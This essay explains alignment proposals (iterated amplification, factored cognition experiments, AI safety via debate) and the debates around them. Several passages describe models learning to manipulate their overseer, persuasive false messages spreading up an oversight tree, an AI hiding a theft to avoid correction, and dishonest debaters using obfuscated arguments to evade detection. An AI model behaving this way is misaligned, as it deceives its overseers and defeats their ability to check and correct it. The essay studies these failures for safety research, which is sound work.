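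Christiano often used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model for amplification. The program searches ahead from a position and finds better moves than its neural network would choose unaided. Training teaches the network to predict those moves, and the next search starts from the improved network. Yudkowsky agreed that this works, but he thought it works because the rules of Go correct the program by determining exactly who has won. People answering hard questions have no outside score to correct them, so he thought amplification could only bring out abilities they would have shown anyway if they had thought for long enough. Christiano accepted that limit but wasn't worried by it, because he thinks people who kept thinking would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

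Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected to the induction itself. He argued that a system is aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. A[n+1] is supposed to take on bigger tasks than A[n], with more options open to it. The induction therefore requires A[n+1] to behave well on the new tasks with its new powers, not only on the tasks A[n] used to do. Armstrong saw no reason to expect that from the procedure alone.

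He also described how an innocent habit could corrupt the loop. Suppose H asks several copies of A[n] for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distil then favours whatever wins H's approval fastest. After a few more rounds, the models are extremely good at manipulating H, and H relies on those same models to detect manipulation. Armstrong thought developers could easily fix this flaw, but he had found it quickly and wanted a principled reason to believe there were no others.

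Wei Dai, who had been questioning Christiano about the scheme since at least 2016, pointed out that Armstrong had relied on a summary that left out corrigibility. Armstrong answered that he doubted the strong form of corrigibility anyway, mostly because he had repeatedly failed to make it work. Armstrong's point about new tasks and powers still applies to a corrigible system, though it is weaker if such a system would ask for help when a task was beyond its ability.

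### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky was excited by the scheme's idea of learning by exact imitation, because it would avoid a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can easily check whether a program does this and reward the AI accordingly, but they can't easily check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. The reward therefore selects for programs that solve cubes, without ruling out those that also do something else. If the AI were an exact copy of a trustworthy person, its output would have only the properties of that person's own work.

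But he thought imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose games a scholar can't tell from the master's. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people exactly would already be enormously powerful, and the scheme would need such an AI before having aligned anything.

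Looser imitation would require less power, but safety would depend on what kind of error the copy makes. Yudkowsky would more or less trust a copy that was just like Christiano but five IQ points dumber, but not one that people merely couldn't tell from a human, since it could have any flaw that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed with most of this but said it was not his plan. He didn't find perfect imitation plausible either, and he proposed two other safeguards. In the first, which he calls informed oversight, a more capable overseer with some view of the model's internal workings judges whether an action has a harmful hidden purpose. The second is a set of techniques for worst-case performance, in which people look for situations where the model would behave badly, or understand it well enough to see that it wouldn't. Christiano said he would be largely convinced that his approach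 was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either safeguard was impossible. No one in the exchange stated a clearer crux, but Yudkowsky had aimed much of his argument at exact imitation instead.

Something similar happened with Yudkowsky's most quantitative argument. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million varied predictors of human behaviour, enough for at least one to be honest. Where they disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and drop the predictors that had done badly. Yudkowsky estimated how many questions this would take. He imagined a system whose members exchange a quadrillion messages, and an attacker who needs a chance of falsifying only a billion of them. A dishonest predictor then has to move just one millionth of its probability away from what people would really say. Each check against a real person multiplies its odds, relative to an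 honest predictor, by $1 - 10^{-6}$, so after a million checks they have fallen only to

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37.$$

Seven million checks bring the odds down to about 1 in 1,000. But among a million predictors, some dishonest ones could gain a lead of 1,000 to 1 through risky bets that happened to succeed, and removing those too takes about 14 million checks. Each check takes a day of human thought, so 14 million would take roughly 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected that developers would have to repeat this work for every bad predictor.

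Christiano's best guess was $O(1)$ checks per bad predictor, meaning a fixed number that doesn't grow with the size of the system. He gave no derivation, saying only that this was a tricky maths problem and that people are good at those. A proof could resolve the difference between 14 million and a small constant, but neither man wrote one. By then it hardly mattered, because Christiano had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons. He had originally listed them as one of three possible techniques when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. Yudkowsky allowed that the million predictors might have been just a concrete illustration. Even so, the illustration received more exact scrutiny than informed oversight, which Christiano was actually relying on.

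Yudkowsky ended with a list of things he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme:

- AI systems able to learn good enough imitations, both of people and of amplified groups of imitations, will arrive before an unaligned AI ends the world.
- The imitations will stay as good as the people they copy, despite their errors.
- Together they will be able to perform a "pivotal act", one that stops others from destroying the world, and the goodness of the parts will govern the whole.
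- Developers can either trust the AI that does the imitating or get honest work out of AIs they don't trust. They can do it with about 100 trustworthy people, and the system will run perhaps 20 times slower than its competitors, not a million times slower.

In a short reply to the list, Christiano said that he thought the disagreement was almost entirely technical, and that needing a million people would not be a dealbreaker. He was stricter than his critic about speed, and considered even a tenfold slowdown almost fatal.

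### How much the person sees

In the pseudocode, H reads the question, but nothing limits how much H may read. Saunders realised that this gap had let people use the same name for two quite different schemes.

In the version with what he calls a high-bandwidth overseer, the overseer H is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task. H can read as much of the material as time allows and look at whatever the helpers send back. Most readers probably picture something like this.

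With a low-bandwidth overseer, H may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. If a task involves a long document, H passes it to other copies without looking at it and works only with tiny extracts. Christiano had guessed that a set of $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and that $10^{30}$ would probably not. A set of $10^8$ is enough for any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about ten words of ordinary English. A set of $10^{30}$ is enough for about 38.

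The restriction is a security measure. Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a copy of H against the system, and that copy could then show the same input to others. Running more copies makes it more likely that one of them will see such an input. If H can see only a limited set of inputs, the developers have some hope of verifying that none of them is an attack.

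Saunders thought that restricting H to a finite set of inputs had serious drawbacks. The developers could in principle write down H's response to every input and replace H with a lookup table, so anyone who doubts that a vast arrangement of lookup tables could do some task should doubt that this scheme could do it. People also have a lot of knowledge that they can use only when they see the whole problem. For example, a translator who sees two words at a time can't draw on a feeling for the sentence. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn the result instead of learning to reason by watching them.

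Saunders also saw that mixing up the two versions could make a reader overconfident. The high-bandwidth version seems plausible because it is easy to understand and avoids some hard philosophical problems. The reader may then count Christiano's optimism as further support, even though that optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Saunders himself had mostly been thinking of the high-bandwidth version, and he became more nervous about whether the approach would work once he saw the difference.

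Dai had been misled for longer. In March 2016 he told Christiano he was assuming that A[1] was like an uploaded human limited to one day of thought, and asked Christiano to correct him if that was wrong. Christiano didn't object, and the picture was roughly right then. Christiano came up with the restriction on inputs that October. In 2018 Dai was still discovering intuitions left over from the old version, and wished Christiano had published a warning in big letters telling readers to throw them out. So for about 18 months Dai, one of the scheme's most persistent critics, had been partly judging a version that Christiano no longer thought most likely to work. Someone who commented on Saunders's post had at first thought the overseer and the human were different characters.

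Yudkowsky's bureaucracy seems to mix the two versions. His workers have a whole day to think, as in the high-bandwidth scheme, but they pass phone numbers without knowing what they lead to, which is closer to the low-bandwidth scheme. This may be part of the reason he could not find a consistent setting of the variables.

Once the versions were separate, Dai could state a dilemma. If H sees large pieces of a task, something in them may corrupt H. If H sees only small pieces, H can't use most of what people know about language and each other's wishes, so H can't tell what the user really wants. Dai therefore saw no clear way for the system to learn corrigibility safely.

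The argument also showed that Dai and Christiano read "corrigibility" differently. Dai had taken it to include being good at understanding the user. Christiano meant only that the system doesn't work against correction, and expected skill at understanding people to come later, as the system grows. By his definition, an AI that hacks a bank because it didn't realise its user would object has made a mistake but is still corrigible, unless it hides the theft to avoid being corrected. Dai replied that Christiano's own article on corrigibility lists helping users to clarify their preferences, which seems to require understanding them. Christiano granted that the article was unclear, and called Dai's dilemma a reasonable objection but not a decisive one.

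The word "alignment" caused the same trouble. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes a terrible moral error. Dai noted that MIRI used the word for a much larger problem, so readers might overestimate what the scheme was meant to achieve. Christiano later published a clarification. As Saunders describes it, the claim is only that the scheme should produce an agent about as capable as some known unaligned algorithm, with no guarantee that the agent never does anything catastrophic.

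Even single lines of the procedure needed clarifying. Christiano's example of a bad way to split up the question of what to do for a user was to ask first what the user's values are and then which behaviour is best according to them. Saunders and Dai guessed different reasons why this was bad. Christiano explained that a search for the best behaviour under some set of values may well arrive at "make sure nobody can interfere". He would rather have H ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", and reject any step that takes control away from the user. Dai thought that if he and Saunders had both misread the passage, more than 80 per cent of readers probably had too.

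Dai then asked for a complete example and offered an ambiguous English sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren for the system to translate. Christiano sketched the first step, in which H tries each place to split the sentence in two, asks helpers for the likely meanings of each half, and asks how plausible each combination of meanings is.

This much detail let Dai find a problem with the procedure itself rather than its wording. An ordinary neural network learns to translate from pairs of sentences, without a theory of grammar. Christiano's tree of questions needs a good deal of linguistics, which might be harder for a model to learn than translation. If so, the loop could get stuck on an intermediate skill while a less careful competitor learns the final task directly. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the scheme. They then discussed whether H's helpers could use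 patterns that work for no known reason, and how to check that such patterns were safe. They now understood the procedure the same way, but disagreed about what it needed from machine learning.

Dai still wanted an example worked out in full, but Christiano seemed too busy to write one, and Dai found it hard to motivate himself to try. He expected to get stuck at some point and not know whether he had lacked the skill, taken a wrong turn several steps earlier, or found something that can't be done. Worked examples can show that something is possible, but they have a real weakness as evidence because they show very little until they are finished.

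### Why neither man changed his rating

Yudkowsky finished his critique still convinced that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. He thought that having any idea that directly addresses even one alignment difficulty was a rare achievement, and he could not point to a MIRI paper that would align an AI either.

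Christiano called the objections legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, "though not his account of my current beliefs". He was confident because he expected most of the same problems to trouble MIRI's own research into the theory of agents, and because he thought nobody had yet tried a direct attack for long enough to give up on it. Yudkowsky was mainly judging whether the scheme would work, while Christiano was mainly deciding what to work on next. Christiano could readily concede flaws because most of them were already on his list of things to solve.

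They also had an older disagreement about Distil, which more detail about Amplify could not have settled. MIRI's researchers argue that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans want many other things, so training an AI toward a goal may not produce an AI with that goal. Christiano replied in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that evolution involved no effort to prevent this. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed even very intelligent animals to be docile, and added that AI developers could also use an overseer nearly as capable as the system in training. He had argued with MIRI before about the size of the gap in ability between overseer and system, and had found their case really unconvincing.

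The pseudocode helped critics, but slowly. Dai had worried earlier that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because it had received at most a tenth as much discussion, and because people who had examined it had not written down their criticisms. Christiano answered that concreteness might more than make up for this, since people can criticise pseudocode and code. The 2018 exchanges support both views. Once critics wrote down what they thought the loop meant, Christiano could correct them in a few lines, but some misreadings had already lasted well over a year.

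So the disagreement over what Christiano was proposing narrowed greatly. The disagreement over whether it would work shifted to the assumptions that people can split hard thinking into small pieces and that an overseer can catch a model with bad aims. Neither man changed his overall judgement. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano was still relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. MIRI still thought his proposals obscured the core difficulty of alignment, and he was not yet convinced that such a difficulty existed. He said he might change his mind after seeing whether AI systems become deceptive, how they respond to simple oversight, and how much progress the field makes. Without waiting for more capable AI, researchers could at least test whether people can split up hard problems, and the research organisation Ought had already started.

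## Testing whether hard problems can be split into small independent parts

Ought is a non-profit whose board included Christiano in 2018. Its researchers gave the name "factored cognition" to the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small parts, each solvable without knowing the whole task. For example, someone could work on one part of a hard physics problem without knowing that the problem is about physics.

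Amplification depends on splitting hard problems into small independent parts because each person in the tree has little time and sees only a fraction of the work. If some kinds of thinking can't be split this way, adding more people won't make the system capable of them. The system might still be safe, but it would be weaker than its competitors, and developers would have a strong reason to train AI some other way.

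OpenAI illustrated an early implementation with the example of defending a network of computers. A person splits the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and the splitting continues until someone only has to decide whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions is awkward because whoever answers it needs to know a good deal about the other two.

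In a presentation, Ought (2018) described how people could test this without any AI. Each person gets one question and about 15 minutes. They can take notes, answer, or send sub-questions to other people, who know nothing about the task beyond what the sub-question contains. Such a group can carry out the steps of any computer program, so if it fails at a problem, the reason must be that people working in short stretches couldn't come up with the right program.

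Ought's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a maths textbook. A reader who has got that far has built up an intuition for the subject by doing many easier exercises. People with 15 minutes each would have to replace that intuition with something they can write down. Even if this were extremely slow, that alone would not refute the hypothesis, because Ought hoped that a trained model would eventually approximate the result without running the whole tree.

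By mid-2018 Ought had done only informal tests with one user at a time. It planned a small trial to find out how much harder splitting a problem becomes with "true isolation" between the people involved.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

That autumn Ben Goldhaber, with help from Ought, ran an experiment in which programmers solved problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to work on the problem, using a shared document and a code editor. The next player, who had seen none of this work beforehand, took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the right answer.

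In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four.

This sounds worse than it was, because the players divided their time among many problems. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about 72 minutes per problem, and the organisers thought one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. So the average problem received about as much work as one person would have needed, and the organisers had expected the relay to be much slower than one person.

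The longest chain's failure is harder to excuse. Its 41 players spent almost seven hours trying to count the numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program recorded the first digit wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player took over. Finding a bug like this requires understanding both the problem and the code, and the ten minutes each player had were not enough for that.

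One player later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it could take the whole turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, which is how factored cognition is meant to work, though on a small scale. For example, one problem about primes needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

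The relay was only a partial test of the hypothesis. Players worked one after another instead of in a tree, and they could all read the original problem and everyone's notes, so the relay tested what people can do in a short time more than what they can do in isolation. Goldhaber drew almost no conclusion about factored cognition. The players' difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, and inexperienced players might have improved with practice.

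### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to isolating the participants. It tested whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. Saunders, who had distinguished the two versions of amplification, was one of the researchers.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of sub-claims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step, such as a sub-claim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one visibly weak step was enough to reject a false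 claim.

The researchers analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When judges saw the steps, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 per cent.

That result depended heavily on the rule for combining the judges' estimates, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. The rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest estimate was under 23 per cent, which nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. Under a more ordinary rule, which required a median estimate of at least 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim.

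The rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about single steps. Ought thought clearer instructions and simpler steps would help, and they might, but some of the errors came from splitting the problem into parts. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the characters were "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The review made it clear that they were adults, but the evidence was too scattered for the opposing expert to fit into a 200-character quote. Another review praised a film by describing its scenes for a whole paragraph, with no single sentence that showed the reviewer liked it. Saunders had raised a similar worry about a translator who sees only two words at a time.

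Amplification also relies on deep trees being better than shallow ones, and the experiment did not show this. Arguments with sub-claims scored 69 per cent and arguments that went straight from quotes to the main claim scored 65 per cent, a gap too small to mean much with 49 claims. Even the setup favoured the deeper arguments, because Ought's staff had picked claims that suited them and some of the judges who assessed them saw more text.

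Ought listed these flaws itself and recommended registering more of the design in advance next time. It does not seem to have published a follow-up experiment. On its *Factored Cognition* page, the next resources listed after this experiment are two tools from 2022 for building programs out of language model calls.

### Whether human organisations are a fair comparison

In 2022 John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected the relay to fail. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said his considered view was usually kinder, but he defended most of the essay in the comments.

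He mainly argued that companies are bad at dividing work among people who understand only their own part, despite strong incentives to do so. He accepted that some problems split well, since assembly lines exist. But a plan to solve alignment this way would have to split every sub-problem, and a single one that people can't split could ruin it. A commenter who had worked on hardware gave an example. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change the algorithm, and nobody will think of that unless one person understands both the laser and the algorithm.

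Wentworth also recalled Christiano telling him in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment. Wentworth asked what the fallback would be when it failed, and Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, which he was doing by 2022. This is weak evidence that an experiment changed a leading researcher's direction, because it rests on a critic's memory from three years earlier. The relay had also finished in 2018, so Wentworth either had another experiment in mind or got the date wrong.

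Wei Dai thought human organisations were a poor guide to HCH. He argued that economists explain most of these organisations' inefficiency by the fact that people in them want different things, whereas everyone in HCH has the same aims and labour is free. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the company to succeed but still had plenty of coordination problems. Someone else supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they switched to a system where each person paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection.

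Dai thought Wentworth was more confident than his argument justified. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but for other reasons.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He pointed out that human organisations have to train each new employee, whereas a tree made of one model has to learn how to work together only once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the scheme depends on it, people should be testing it. He also thought that a group of copies of himself would do fine, mainly because they would work in small teams and refuse to form a bureaucracy. By then, the two disagreed more about whether HCH was a sensible way to organise copies of a person than about whether the copies could work together.

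Wentworth also had an objection that doesn't depend on anyone being selfish. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the question and sends back a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. Others find it gripping and pass it on. In a big enough tree there will be many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be the ones people are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true.

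The relay could hardly have changed either man's mind, because both had expected it to go badly. Before anyone played, Shah wrote that one hard problem would probably take more than 1,500 turns, over 50 times as long as a person working alone would need. For an easier problem, he guessed that the fifth player might ignore the notes and solve it. A participant told Wentworth that something like this happened.

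One researcher who had followed Ought's work explained that a failure would be only weak evidence against factored cognition, because Ought had looked for tests that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, not ones that would refute the hypothesis if they failed. Suppose you think the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and that beginners would pass a very hard test 5 per cent of the time if it is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A pass should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to 83 per cent, but a failure should lower it only to 49 per cent.

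Another commenter complained that people could go on forever trading real-world examples for and against splitting problems, and asked what preregistration would look like in this field. Preregistration would have helped here, because if Shah, Dai and Wentworth had each written down beforehand which result would change their minds, they might have noticed that the relay couldn't change them. Instead, everyone accepted what had happened in the relay, and the dispute shifted to whether teams of people can stand in for copies of a model.

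### A million steps without an error

Language models have since made it possible to run the experiment with actual copies. EleutherAI, a research collective, ran an early version by splitting up arithmetic tasks that GPT-3 could not otherwise do. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and a single mistake makes it fail.

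They gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move, the system kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from calls where the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

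If each answer is right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through all $s$ moves is at least

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

Suppose the model is wrong once in a thousand answers. Without voting ($k = 1$), it has essentially no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and his co-authors required a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

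This result is much better than the relay's. A checker that looks at every small step can keep errors from building up, which none of the 41 programmers could do. But Meyerson and his co-authors supplied both the strategy and the size of the steps. They distinguish insight (working out how to solve a problem) from execution (following the plan), and say they tested only execution. Ought had already assumed in 2018 that people could execute any program in small pieces, and was worried about whether they could find the right program. Meyerson's team also tried letting models choose the splits, and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

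Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason, so copies of a model can share a weakness even on a simple puzzle. Copies of one model may have no office politics, but if Wentworth's gripping message fools one of them, it will probably fool most of them, and they will vote for the wrong answer.

### Splits that exist and splits that models find

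Whether a suitable split always exists now has a partial answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a language model that can pause, hand a sub-problem to a fresh copy of itself, and get back only the answer. They proved that such a model can solve any problem a computer can solve, while each copy reads very little. If the problem is $n$ symbols long and takes a computer $T$ steps, each copy needs room for only about

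$$n + O(\log T)$$

symbols. The logarithm grows so slowly that going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

In the proof, copies simulate a computer. For example, one copy reports what is in a memory cell at one moment by asking other copies about the moment before. Yudkowsky feared almost exactly this in 2018: workers mechanically running a program that none of them understands. Every copy can also read the whole problem, so the parts are small but not independent in Ought's sense. And the theorem starts from a program that already solves the problem, so it doesn't show how to find one.

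Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose its own splits. Their system stores a long prompt outside the model, and the model writes code to search it and calls itself on the parts that seem relevant. The system handled inputs more than ten times longer than the model could normally read. With GPT-5, its median gain over a method that summarises the text as it goes was 26 per cent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models learn a similar scheme, in which each copy of the model sees only its own sub-problem.

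Engineers have also succeeded with splits they design themselves. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that scored 100 per cent on AndroidWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a phone. The system's five agents have separate roles, such as planning and carrying out actions, and each receives only the information its role requires.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the fairest comparison between teams and single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

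These agents were not competing for promotion, so the losses are evidence for Wentworth's view that coordination takes a lot of resources even among workers who want the same thing. The losses don't refute Dai, because the budget was fixed and he asked what happens when labour is free.

None of this work fully tests the original hypothesis, mostly because of who chose the split and how much each worker saw.

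| Work | Who chose the split | What each worker saw |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The players, as they went | The problem and all earlier notes |
| Ought, film reviews | Experts who had read the whole review | One step of an argument |
| Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers, in advance | The strategy, the disks and the last move |
| Yang and colleagues, theorem | The researchers, in the proof | The whole problem and one small question |
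| Zhang and colleagues | The model, as it went | Extracts, though the main call could look anywhere |

Zhang and his co-authors come closest to a direct test, but their tasks were hard mainly because there was so much to read. The textbook exercise is hard because it requires ideas that people usually take weeks to develop. To test splitting directly, researchers would give a model problems like that exercise, limit how long each call can work, and stop any call from seeing the whole task. They would then compare the results with those of the same model working without these limits. They would also need to check whether people can follow each step and would approve of it, since Ought wanted splitting for safety as well as ability.

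The reason for splitting problems has also changed. In 2018, splitting was supposed to turn a weak, trustworthy model into a strong one. Kim and his co-authors found that once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding more agents tended to make results worse, so splitting may help less as models improve. But people still need a way to check work that is too long or difficult for them. The film review experiment is more relevant to that purpose, and it went less well than the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

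## Debate: a flaw found by trial, and the protocols that answer it

In a debate, a second AI system helps people check the first one's answer by looking for mistakes in it. Debate is a clearer example than amplification of how a worked design can change its inventors' minds. They stated a theorem about what debate could do, tested the rules with people and published what went wrong.

### The 2018 game and its promise

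*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game with two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train the systems by having them play against each other, and can then use a system's opening answer without holding a debate.

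A debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge relies on the debaters to pick the path that matters. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge likes the sound of Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They argue only about the passport, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

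The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for a particular kind of question, but they also gave a theoretical reason for hope. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If one AI system proposes answers to such a judge, the judge can handle any question whose answer has a short proof (the class NP). With two systems, Alice wins if she can make a statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement that works, and so on until the judge sides with her:

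$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Questions of this form with polynomially many turns make up the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So if both debaters play perfectly, a quick judge can correctly answer questions that might take exponentially long to work out.

For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below $2^{200}$ and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime. The judge has done only some addition and one test, whereas the best counting method that Irving and his co-authors knew of would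 take on the order of $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's because he has to know which half is wrong in every round. The obvious way to find out is to count the primes himself, which he can do because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors listed this assumption among the model's simplifications, along with a judge who never makes mistakes.

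They also played an informal game in which two people argued about whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult. But both players could see the photograph, so the honest one always knew which detail was false.

### Fixing the rules one cheat at a time

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI, with Irving as one of its four main researchers, tried debate on harder questions. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that the aim was to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the judge has no expertise in the subject. People played every role, and the questions were physics puzzles that have clear answers but confuse most people. One expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one.

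Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the problems they met and the rule they changed for each. Some problems involved the judges. The online workers they hired were often inattentive, so they accepted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition was meant to keep the debates hard for the judges.

Dishonest debaters could do well in free conversation by being evasive and steering the judge away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers introduced structured rounds. Each debater stated explicit claims, the opponent could object, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. Dishonest debaters could still choose claims that were all true but misleading together, so the researchers added a rule letting the opponent make the next round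 about whether the claims supported the answer.

Ambiguity was harder to fix. A debater could use a vague word early on and later pick whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the developers save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't tailor its reply because it has no access to what was said afterward. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version of the trials a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

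Debates about probabilities needed their own scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the judge prefers whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points over an honest opponent when the claim is true but loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

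### A flaw that neither debater can find

One kind of cheating still worked after all of these fixes. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error somewhere, without knowing where. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that it is prime.

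1. Bob runs a test that says the number is not prime. He supports it with a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about such numbers.
2. Alice picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely to be false.
3. Bob knows that at least one of her claims must be false, but he can't say which. If he could do that reliably, he could factor the number.
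4. Bob guesses, and Alice splits the range he picks in the same way. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million possible ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor. Bob has almost certainly ended up in a range where Alice's claim is true.
5. Alice says the same about Bob's proof. She claims that one of his two steps must be wrong, though she doesn't know which.

This is much like the prime-counting debate, except that Bob can no longer tell which half is wrong. The judge sees two arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains a mistake but can't point to it. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in Alice's.

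Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so that Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her. They worried more about arguments that don't look suspicious, and gave a recipe for them. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then claims both A and "A implies F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, so exactly one is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

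As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do something similar for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. They drew up two as trees of sub-questions, and one had around 30 parts with less than half of it filled in. Judges often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single part for the honest side to win. Experts may know the answer from experience with similar problems, which gives them nothing to show a layperson.

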